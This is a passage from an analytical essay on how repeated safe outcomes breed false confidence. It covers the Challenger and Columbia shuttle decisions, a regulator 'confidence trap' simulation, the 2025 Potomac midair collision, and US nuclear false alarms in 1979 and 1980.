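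So normalization explains the decisions up to 1984 better than it explains why the engineers who later objected could not stop the launch. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reexamined the decision, quotes Mulloy's reply: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then talked privately, voted without the engineers, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that this one was unsafe. Nobody had collected the data they needed, because NASA had treated the damage as a minor problem for years.

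This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but that doesn't clear everyone of blame. Mulloy could have sincerely believed the earlier reviews and still held the people who questioned them to an unfair standard.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

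Engineers did not all agree. For the main engines alone, those at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer advising NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, said 1 in 100,000.

By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, roughly what the working engineers expected, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The shuttle changed over those years, and NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the final record doesn't measure the exact risk in 1986. But it is close to the engineers' estimate, and no plausible allowance for those changes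 would make the managers' figure credible.

Before Challenger's final launch, however, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%, so the record was only weak evidence against their estimate. By the method used earlier for the minister's river, 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk as high as 12% per flight.

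Managers seem not to have derived their estimate of the shuttle's reliability from its flights. Feynman quoted a NASA document arguing that, because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also left open whether the exaggeration was meant for people inside or outside NASA, so the figure may not be what managers privately believed.

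Feynman thought managers should have learned more from the near-misses than from the safe landings. They had reasoned that because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, the seal had a safety factor of three. He compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the crack shows that there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Without understanding why the beam cracked, engineers cannot know that the next crack will stop at the same depth.

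### Success as a reason to trim margins

Success can also make a system more dangerous by changing how people run it. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that repeated successes change what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system as they learn from experience, which Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning. A safety margin that has never been needed looks wasteful, so someone reduces it, and if nothing goes wrong, the smaller margin starts to look generous too. They argue that fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

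If they are right, the hazard grows along with the clean record, as in the earlier example of a hazard that doubles every year.

Feynman found a good example in the turbine blades of the fuel pumps in the space shuttle's main engine. Under the original rule, NASA could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. When blades began to crack, NASA limited them to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. This removed the original safety factor of two. Eventually NASA argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke completely, and so treated cracks as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem.

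Feynman conceded that this last view might be correct. Engineers had also changed the shape and coating of the blades, and the new ones had not cracked so far. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always continue until there is a disaster, because engineers sometimes fix the problem first.

### Foam on the way to Columbia

Pieces of the insulating foam on the space shuttle's external fuel tank broke off during launch, which the original requirements did not allow. The orbiter, the part that carried the crew, had heat-resistant tiles so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into some of them left a mark. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said they would have had difficulty approving the launch if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle had returned safely,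 and they approved the next launch.

The board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near the point where the orbiter joined the tank. Images from 72 missions showed the ramp clearly enough to tell whether it had lost foam, and it had on seven of them, or about 10%, including Columbia's last flight. NASA had not noticed two of the earlier six losses until the board asked it to review the images.

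When NASA saw the first of these foam losses, in June 1983, it repaired the tiles and declared the matter resolved without correcting the cause. By 1990 it was describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that the repairs took time between flights. After another large piece came off in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue.

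In October 2002, a piece of the ramp hit one of the boosters. Until then, managers had classified every ramp loss they knew of as an anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study. It was due after the next launch, and they later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's mission.

At the review for the next flight, managers heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the ramp. Only the flights on which the ramp lost foam tested whether a shuttle could survive such a loss, so the total of 112 was nearly irrelevant. By the usual 5% standard, three harmless losses cannot rule out a 63% chance that the next one will destroy the shuttle, and even six could not rule out a 39% chance.

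NASA's safety office also told the review that there was a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's own count implies a chance of about 90%.

NASA had already had a narrower escape in December 1988, when debris from a booster damaged the shuttle Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a whole tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the missing tile. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA changed the material on the booster and considered the matter closed, although the plate's location had nothing to do with how well the shuttle could withstand debris.

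On an earlier shuttle flight, mission control had asked the crew to inspect damage with a camera. When foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, managers regarded foam as a maintenance problem and declined requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up.

### Why the lesson of Challenger did not last

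NASA learned a lot from Challenger, but much of it was about O-rings. It spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters before flying again, replaced the managers responsible, and began keeping better records of anomalies. The foam was a problem in a different part of the shuttle, and there NASA still treated past survival as evidence of safety.

Some of the new safeguards were also weaker than they looked. The Rogers Commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. The agency created the office, but each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to that center's director. Vaughan adds that these staff were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee.

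Elected officials contributed to this. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut staff and handed more safety oversight to contractors. Vaughan criticizes the commission for blaming NASA's leaders for earlier safety cuts without mentioning the budget decisions that had forced those cuts. This left the White House and Congress free to repeat those decisions. By 2002, managers were also working towards a February 2004 deadline to launch a part of the International Space Station, which left little time for problems they did not consider serious.

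After Challenger, shuttles flew 87 times without a loss. Even if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 42% chance of 87 flights without one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a senior NASA official told a hearing in September 2001 that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The reforms made after Challenger had become a reason for confidence. Under one of them, NASA labelled anomalies "in-family" if they resembled earlier ones, so that engineers could concentrate on new problems. Foam loss received this label, so it got less attention as it recurred.

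Columbia is a clearer case of normalization than Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for memos like Boisjoly's from the years before the accident and found no record of growing concern about foam. People may have forgotten the lessons of Challenger, but Vaughan thinks it is impossible to know how much forgetting contributed, because budget cuts were undoing the reforms at the same time. A recent disaster does seem to have made NASA quicker to react. BTW Media notes that the agency stopped flying again when the first flight after Columbia also lost foam.

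### The hindsight objection

Researchers mostly look for the normalization of deviance after a disaster, which causes the same problem as searching for near-misses only after accidents. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and engineers expected many anomalies on every mission. Suppose NASA had accepted 100 faults and one of them eventually destroyed a shuttle. Investigators would trace that fault through years of reviews and find that managers had repeatedly accepted it. The other 99 faults, which did no harm, would have the same history. Officials therefore could not tell from the history alone which fault to worry about, and they could never launch a shuttle if they stopped for all 100.

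Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing how each decision looked at the time. For the same reason, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette. It argued that someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers did not think that about the next flight.

This is a fair point about the managers' state of mind, but Feynman's criticism was mainly about evidence. Surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little evidence that the second will be safe, whatever the player believes. His criticism would have been just as valid if Challenger had landed safely, because nobody understood what determined how deeply the gas would burn into the O-rings. Ray and Boisjoly also objected before the accident, so the danger was visible beforehand.

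Their objections suggest a way to tell unjustified acceptance of a warning sign from ordinary learning. Organizations have to revise their standards as they gain experience, and engineers are right to relax a limit if they have learned why it was too strict. Officials should worry when a standard has been relaxed only because nothing has gone wrong. One check is to ask whether reviewers would have approved the present condition if someone had proposed it at the start. In the case of foam, the engineers of the first flight had already said they would have found it difficult to give that approval.

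Defenders can also point out that the same pattern recurred 17 years later in a part of the shuttle unrelated to the boosters. But both cases come from one agency, and the investigators of the second already knew the theory. Vaughan served on the board's staff, and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

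Popular use of the term "normalisation of deviance" makes the idea harder to test. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* applies it to skipped checklists and silenced alarms, like those in the hospital that Banja describes, while cautioning that the idea is not about rule-breaking as such. At NASA, the equipment deviated, and people accepted the deviation through the official procedure. Enforcing the rules can deal with a skipped checklist, but at NASA stricter enforcement would mostly have produced more of the same reviews. If the term covers both cases, it fits almost any accident, since investigators can nearly always find a rule that someone had got used to breaking.

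A proper test would follow many organizations with similar faults, including those that never had an accident, and see whether the ones that kept relaxing their standards fared worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made a limited comparison of the shuttle program's practices with those of institutions known for high reliability, and found that the program fell short. But it did this after the accident, and a list of good practices does not show how many deviations those institutions tolerate.

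*Paradox of Success*, by Smith and co-authors, offers better evidence because it did not select its cases by looking for disasters. It followed airlines and trucking companies over ten years in which their industries changed radically. The more successful a company had been, the more it kept to its old strategy after the change, and its performance fell as a result. In a related laboratory experiment, people who had done well were more confident in their strategy and sought less information from critics. The study supports the idea that success makes organizations slow to notice that their methods have stopped working. However, it measured business performance, and a failing business strategy shows up in the accounts within a few years. A shuttle program with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster per flight can fly dozens of times before anyone receives comparable evidence.

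## How regulators lose concern in quiet years

NASA judged the safety of its own shuttles, but most dangerous technologies have a separate regulator. Regulators live through the same quiet years as the operators they oversee and depend on those operators for much of their information, though having no launch schedule to keep might make them harder to reassure. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *Frontiers in Operations*, argue that an absence of disasters can lead regulators and operators into a "confidence trap", in which trust rises, oversight weakens and a disaster becomes more likely. They built a computer simulation of this process.

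### The model, step by step

The model's documentation, *Supplement S1*, follows a technology such as a type of aircraft or a chemical plant for ten years. At first, parts fail often. Engineers learn from the failures, so common ones become rarer, and the people involved take this as a sign that the technology is safe. Most quantities in the model run from 0 to 1. Each month, perceived risk moves part of the way towards the level that the current rate of failures suggests:

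change in perceived risk = (failure signal − perceived risk) / 24

The 24 is a delay in months, which represents the time people take to gather information and change their minds. If perceived risk is 0.8 and the failure signal is 0.2, perceived risk falls by 0.6 / 24, or 0.025, in a month. That narrows the gap between them, so perceived risk falls by less the next month. If the failure signal stayed at 0.2, perceived risk would fall to about 0.42 after two years.

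Trust in the operator rises as perceived risk falls, and cooperation rises with trust:

change in trust = (1 − perceived risk − trust) / 12

cooperation = 0.5 × trust / 0.8

The 0.5 is the level of cooperation that the industry regards as normal, and the 0.8 is a reference level of trust. Cooperation here mostly means a willingness to relax safeguards, for example by letting an operator postpone maintenance. It reduces the capacity to prevent disasters that the regulator and operator think they need:

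desired prevention capacity = 1 − cooperation

Actual capacity moves towards the desired level with another 24-month delay. Once everything has adjusted, a perceived risk of 0.8 gives trust of 0.2, cooperation of 0.125 and prevention capacity of 0.875. A perceived risk of 0.2 gives trust of 0.8, cooperation of 0.5 and prevention capacity of 0.5. If minor failures stop and perceived risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as a result, the technology eventually loses over 40% of its protection.

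Meanwhile, the operator trades some safety for productivity, and the industry's standards go out of date as the technology changes. Both make a dangerous event more likely. A disaster happens when that likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity:

disaster size = 100 × (likelihood of a dangerous event − prevention capacity), or zero if this is negative

The trap depends on people judging the danger by how often common failures occur. In the model, however, a disaster becomes more likely as standards and daily operations slip. A minister would make the same mistake if she judged the city's flood walls by how rarely its pumps broke down.

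### Ten simulated years

In the main simulation, perceived risk falls as failures become rare. Around month 52, safety has slipped so far that insiders go public. Their whistleblowing raises concern for a while but doesn't restore enough protection, and the disaster comes at about month 63. Perceived risk then jumps and the industry reviews its practices, but the drive for reform dies out about 30 months after it peaks, and safety slowly starts to erode again.

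Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential numbers in the model by 10%. A disaster still occurred in all 24 runs, though its timing and size varied. Larger changes had more effect, as the table shows.

| Change to the model | Result over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | Disaster at about month 63 |
| Reference level of trust raised from 0.8 to 1.0 | A much later and less severe disaster |
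| Initial safety raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | A slower drift into disaster |
| Normal cooperation cut from 0.5 to 0.3 or less | No disaster |
| Insiders go public when the safety gap reaches 0.56 instead of 0.72 | No disaster, but six rounds of whistleblowing |
| Effect of technical safety standards doubled | No disaster, but only just |

In the last case, prevention capacity was 0.45 and the likelihood of a dangerous event was 0.43 at the end of the ten years, so the disaster had probably only been postponed.

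The simulation supports the idea that a regulator and an operator could drift into disaster without anyone being corrupt or reckless, but it cannot show how often this happens. Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the numbers so that the model would reproduce the history of an Alaska Airlines accident, and *Supplement S1* acknowledges that other values can produce very different behaviour. Changing one number by 10% is a fairly weak test when nobody has measured the true values. Normal cooperation in a real industry might as easily be 0.3 as 0.5, and at 0.3 the simulated disaster did not happen.

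Cutting cooperation appears beneficial partly because, in the equations, cooperation only reduces prevention capacity. Bhardwaj and Akkermans set out to find a level of cooperation that is neither too high nor too low, but these equations include no harm from too little. In practice, an operator that expects suspicion from its regulator may report fewer problems.

The model also leaves out luck. It assumes a disaster happens as soon as protection falls short, but a real operator can run with too little protection for decades without one. Including luck would make the quiet period longer and give both sides even more reason to feel confident.

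### Too much cooperation, or capture?

Bhardwaj and Akkermans argue that regulators cannot do their work without relying on operators, and that everyday demands and constraints lead them to cooperate too much. They resist explaining man-made disasters by regulatory capture, the usual explanation for weak oversight. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, for example because officials hope for jobs in the industry or fear its friends in the legislature.

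Regulatory capture and fading concern are hard to tell apart from the outside. Both lead to lax oversight in quiet years, and both are compatible with a burst of strictness after a disaster, since even a captured regulator has to answer to an angry public.

Officials in a confidence trap think the system is safe, so good evidence of danger should change what they do. Officials captured by the industry they regulate may already know about the danger but resist fixing it because the industry would have to pay. In a confidence trap, regulators should be most lenient with operators that have clean records, whereas captured regulators should favor operators with influence. Comparing how one regulator treats many companies would therefore distinguish the two explanations better than studying a single disaster.

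Some remedies would help whether regulators have been captured or have lost concern. Bhardwaj and Akkermans recommend limits on the "revolving door" between operators and regulators, though reformers more often propose such limits to address capture. A former airline manager who joins the regulator may be loyal to old colleagues, but may also sincerely believe that their airline is safe.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

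On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB's investigation mostly concerned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, including the air traffic control system that it runs itself.

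The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river's eastern bank at a maximum of 200 feet and passed beneath the path of airplanes landing on runway 33. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane. To keep the aircraft apart, controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Visual separation had no minimum distance, while the rules otherwise required 500 feet of vertical or a mile and a half of horizontal distance.

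On the night of the DCA midair collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the airplane in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had never positively identified it. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which describes the reliance on visual separation as normalization of deviance. Some pilots had come to answer controllers before they had found the other aircraft, and the controller on duty had seen visual separation work so often that he probably did not expect it to fail.

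Close encounters were common. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, on about 1.6% of airline flights. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, since a mile is a safe distance if each pilot knows where the other is. But in 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and in all 85 the airliner was coming in to land.

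The FAA first charted the area's helicopter routes in 1986, and the routes then went almost 39 years without a collision like this one. A record of that length cannot rule out a hazard of 7% a year, by the method used earlier for the minister's river. Even this calculation assumes a constant hazard, and traffic at the airport had been increasing.

Several organizations held parts of the evidence, as the table shows.

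| Record | What it contained | Who could see it | What they did with it before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month | FAA air traffic managers | Did not use it to count close encounters |
| Automated risk reports | 874 flagged encounters from June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA air traffic managers and a national data-sharing program | Reviewed them and classed none as a near midair collision |
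| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year | Airlines and the data-sharing program | Reviewed them without identifying a heightened risk |
| Army near-miss reports | Nothing from the area | The Army | Had nothing to review |

### Records that nobody analysed

The FAA used its radar tracks mainly to study how efficiently traffic moved. After the collision, analysts used the same data to count close encounters and check how high the helicopters had flown. About half of the helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The limit therefore gave little protection, but the FAA had not been tracking how often helicopters exceeded it.

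The Army could have corrected its pilots, but it did not know either. It had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, though Defense Department policy required one. An Army safety official testified that nobody had funded it. The only Army battalion that routinely flew in the area had no reports on file about hazards there, so the Army's near-miss record for the area was clean only because nobody had reported anything. The battalion's safety officer, also a pilot, spent about a quarter of his safety time on aviation and the rest on ground safety and occupational health.

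Some of the missing information would probably have changed what people did. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that helicopter operators did not know their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after learning this during the investigation.

The FAA's rules also required it to review the helicopter route charts every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington area. The NTSB concluded that these reviews would have given the FAA a chance to notice how close Route 4 was to the landing path.

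These failures are only indirect evidence of a confidence trap, because nobody can be reassured by data they haven't examined. People who feel safe have less reason to look for problems, which may be why no one at the FAA counted the encounters. But the Army's lack of money and staff would have had the same result even if its officers had been worried.

### Records that looked reassuring

A computer system scanned radar data for encounters that might be dangerous and sent the most serious to the FAA's quality assurance staff. The staff reviewed 874 reports from the Washington area and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes an encounter at less than 500 feet that creates a possibility of collision. Homendy explains that the reviews were subjective and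 that staff mostly checked whether people had complied with the rules.

Reviews of encounters under visual separation were almost bound to be reassuring. The rules set no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking them. The reviewers also looked at encounters one at a time, and each had ended safely. The danger would have been clearer if they had added the encounters up and asked how many more the airport could have before one went wrong, but the FAA did not routinely combine its proximity data this way.

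Controllers in the airport's tower used the same kind of report as a warning. As members of a working group on helicopter traffic, they studied the automated reports to find where a collision was most likely. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the point where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The collision later happened in one of the three. The FAA's charting office had rejected the proposal because the agency used "hotspots" for places on the ground.

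Comparisons with other airports were reassuring too. A senior official said the FAA's nationwide analyses of collision risk had not shown Reagan National to be an outlier. But those analyses combined all of an airport's traffic and did not assess helicopters separately.

Airliners also carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. It does not give these orders to airplanes descending below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms so close to the ground. The closest encounters on the approach to Reagan National's runway 33 happened at a few hundred feet, so they could not trigger these orders. Near the airport, the system gave 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. An official who relied on this figure would have thought the airport safer than most.

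The controllers had identified the dangerous spot more than two years before the accident, so they did not need hindsight to see the risk. The FAA can fairly reply that the encounters look more alarming in hindsight. It had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could say whether 15,214 encounters was unusual for a busy airport with helicopters nearby.

### Warnings that managers turned down

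Managers received some explicit warnings. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. The tower's working group then proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33, and its members say they raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find records of the requests or any replies, so this account relies on the members' memories.

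In 2023 the regional control center asked to lower the good-weather limit on landings on the airport's main runway from 36 an hour to 32. According to the tower's operations manager, district managers called the request "too political" and told staff to drop it. Controllers dealt with the heavy traffic by sending some arrivals to runway 33, as they did with the jet that crashed.

A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports that made the tower look bad, and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns. In Bhardwaj and Akkermans' simulation, insiders who spoke out early could prevent the disaster. Retaliation like the kind she described would make people wait longer to speak out.

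False confidence does not fully explain these refusals. A manager who rejects a safety request as too political may well believe that the airport is safe, but that is not the reason given. The dispute over landings looks more like capture, or at least ordinary political pressure. Airlines wanted to use the airport, and federal law allowed seven more takeoffs and landings an hour than the FAA's own regulation did. Capture by the airlines does not explain Route 4 well, though, because the route endangered their passengers for the convenience of helicopter operators, most of them military.

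The collision also doesn't match the model's assumption that everyone perceives the same level of risk. The controllers in the working group were worried for years, while the managers who could have moved the route apparently were not. In this respect the collision is closer to the Challenger case, where engineers' concern did not reach the people who made the decision.

The NTSB's final report listed the FAA's failures first among the probable causes. The agency had placed a helicopter route too close to a landing path, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, heavy workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors. It made 50 recommendations, 33 of them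 to the FAA.

By the time the report came out, the FAA had already made the changes the controllers had wanted. In February 2025 it limited landings on the main runway to 30 an hour, a lower limit than the control center had asked for. On 14 March, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. This fits the surge of concern in the simulation, though public anger would have pushed a captured agency in the same direction. Apart from the crash, much of the evidence for closing the route had been in the FAA's records for years.

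## What governments concluded from nuclear close calls, false alarms and epidemics

National leaders and their advisers have to judge dangers, such as nuclear war and invasion, that are rarer than air crashes and far more destructive. Their papers often stay secret for decades, but those now public record what some of them concluded from close calls. Private papers are better evidence of concern than press statements, because officials speaking publicly usually have to reassure voters, allies and enemies.

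### A bomber over North Carolina

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb buried itself in mud, and the other came down by parachute and caught in a tree. In that second bomb, the crash had set off most of the steps that lead to a nuclear explosion. An engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented the explosion.

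Bill Stevens, who ran nuclear safety at Sandia, observed that some people will think the bomb worked as designed in the crash (the resilient reading), and others that only one switch prevented a catastrophe (the vulnerable reading). Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, took the vulnerable reading. According to a top-secret record from 1963, he told officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. By the usual 5% standard, a switch that has held in one crash could still have a 95% chance of failing in the next, so McNamara was right not to be reassured by it.

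Yet US bombers kept flying with live nuclear weapons until 1968. By then, two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland, had scattered plutonium. Officials kept bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, and they may have considered such an attack a greater danger than an accident. The continued flights therefore don't prove that officials had relaxed about accidents.

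### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

At 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call saying that about 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff. Gates wrote that Brzezinski, expecting everyone to be dead within half an hour, did not wake his wife, and that he was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

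Software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent this from happening again.

Less than three months later, a different fault produced more false warnings. A NORAD computer constantly sent messages to other command posts reporting that zero missiles were on their way. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command received reports of 2 missiles and then 200, and told its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD modified its program to catch a repeat, but on 6 June a similar error got through and the crews started their engines again.

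The next day Harold Brown, the defense secretary, sent Carter a memo about the incidents, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). He called the situation "very serious" and admitted that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, but he remained confident that the people who checked the warnings would prevent any irreversible action. He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the problem with as little publicity as possible. About a week later, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he suggested answers for the press, including that there was "no chance" the United States would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

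In the terms used earlier for the flood walls, Brown thought that initiating events were more common than he had believed but that the barrier was strong. Both conclusions were reasonable. He also warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. Only his phrase "no chance", which he had drafted for the public, went beyond the evidence.

Other officials focused more on the safeguards that kept a false alarm from leading to war. Brzezinski assured Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the command center staff had "performed well" on 3 June. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador that human judgment removed any danger of war. But Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had written after the November incident that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency"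 about handling them disturbed him.

Even people who found the warnings frightening could treat the paperwork as routine. William Odom, the aide who telephoned Brzezinski in November, had described another false warning as "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. But in *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) advised Brzezinski to let Carter read Brown's full explanation of the November incident "if only for the record".

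### Did the safeguards work?

The Senate asked two of its members to investigate the June alerts. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, concluded that the country had not been close to unleashing nuclear war, and that "the total system worked properly" because people had caught the machine's error. They were less reassured about how the system was managed, because four Air Force commands shared responsibility for it and the Pentagon bought computers for it under the same rules as computers for payroll. They also wondered whether the controllers could have recognized a real attack that began just after false data had confused them.

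The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories of dangerous technologies. According to the first, good organizations can run them safely with enough training and backup. According to the second, serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan had expected the history of nuclear weapons to support the first theory, but decided that the second fit it better.

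Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, argued that the errors behind the false warnings could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In his view, officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a misplaced tape for faults that were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. He also argued that officials were reluctant to learn from their mistakes because they had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

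The events of 3 June support Sagan's view that safeguards can create risks of their own. According to Hart and Goldwater, an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that kind of conference automatically triggered an instruction for the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

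The safeguard was more than luck, however. The satellites and radars that detect missiles sent some of their data directly to the command posts, so a faulty message computer could not alter it, and on 3 and 6 June that data showed no attack. Sagan's example of a simultaneous missile test would also have required a fairly unlikely coincidence. Brown put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If each test and each of the three main false warnings occupied controllers for half an hour, the chance that any test overlapped with a warning was about 2%.

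A political crisis would be a harder test, because officers would be more willing to believe a warning and both sides might be moving their forces. Hart and Goldwater's figures are weak evidence of how officers would perform in one. From January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America. If all of these tested human judgment, the lack of any disastrous mistake rules out a failure rate above about 2%. But only four incidents went as far as the higher-level conference, and four successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 53%. None of the four took place during a superpower confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. The detections were also becoming more frequent, with 78 conferences in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

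Agencies may also have remembered the incidents as less alarming than they were. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of error almost from the start of the November alert. But the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

These close calls did concern officials enough to release money. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of funds. Afterwards, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the new test facility began work in September 1980.

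Officials got that far only after embarrassing failures. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. It said officials had not acted effectively on its earlier recommendations, and the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alerts. In 1985 GAO testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip, test procedures and facilities had cost over $16 million. False events continued even so. GAO also found no evidence that Congress was getting the quarterly progress reports it had recommended. That could reflect fading concern, though agencies neglect reports for many reasons.

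The record supports Sagan's account of how the system failed and Brown's explanation of why those failures did not lead to war. It gives only limited support to the idea that near-misses make leaders complacent. Brown was more worried in June 1980 than before, and his worry had practical results.

### Why experts disagree about how close history came

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, warns that some people may expect nuclear deterrence to last indefinitely because it has held for more than 70 years. McDermott adds that as fewer people remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki, images of the destruction lose their power as an emotional safeguard. This is a plausible argument about how people may come to feel, but not a measurement of their attitudes.

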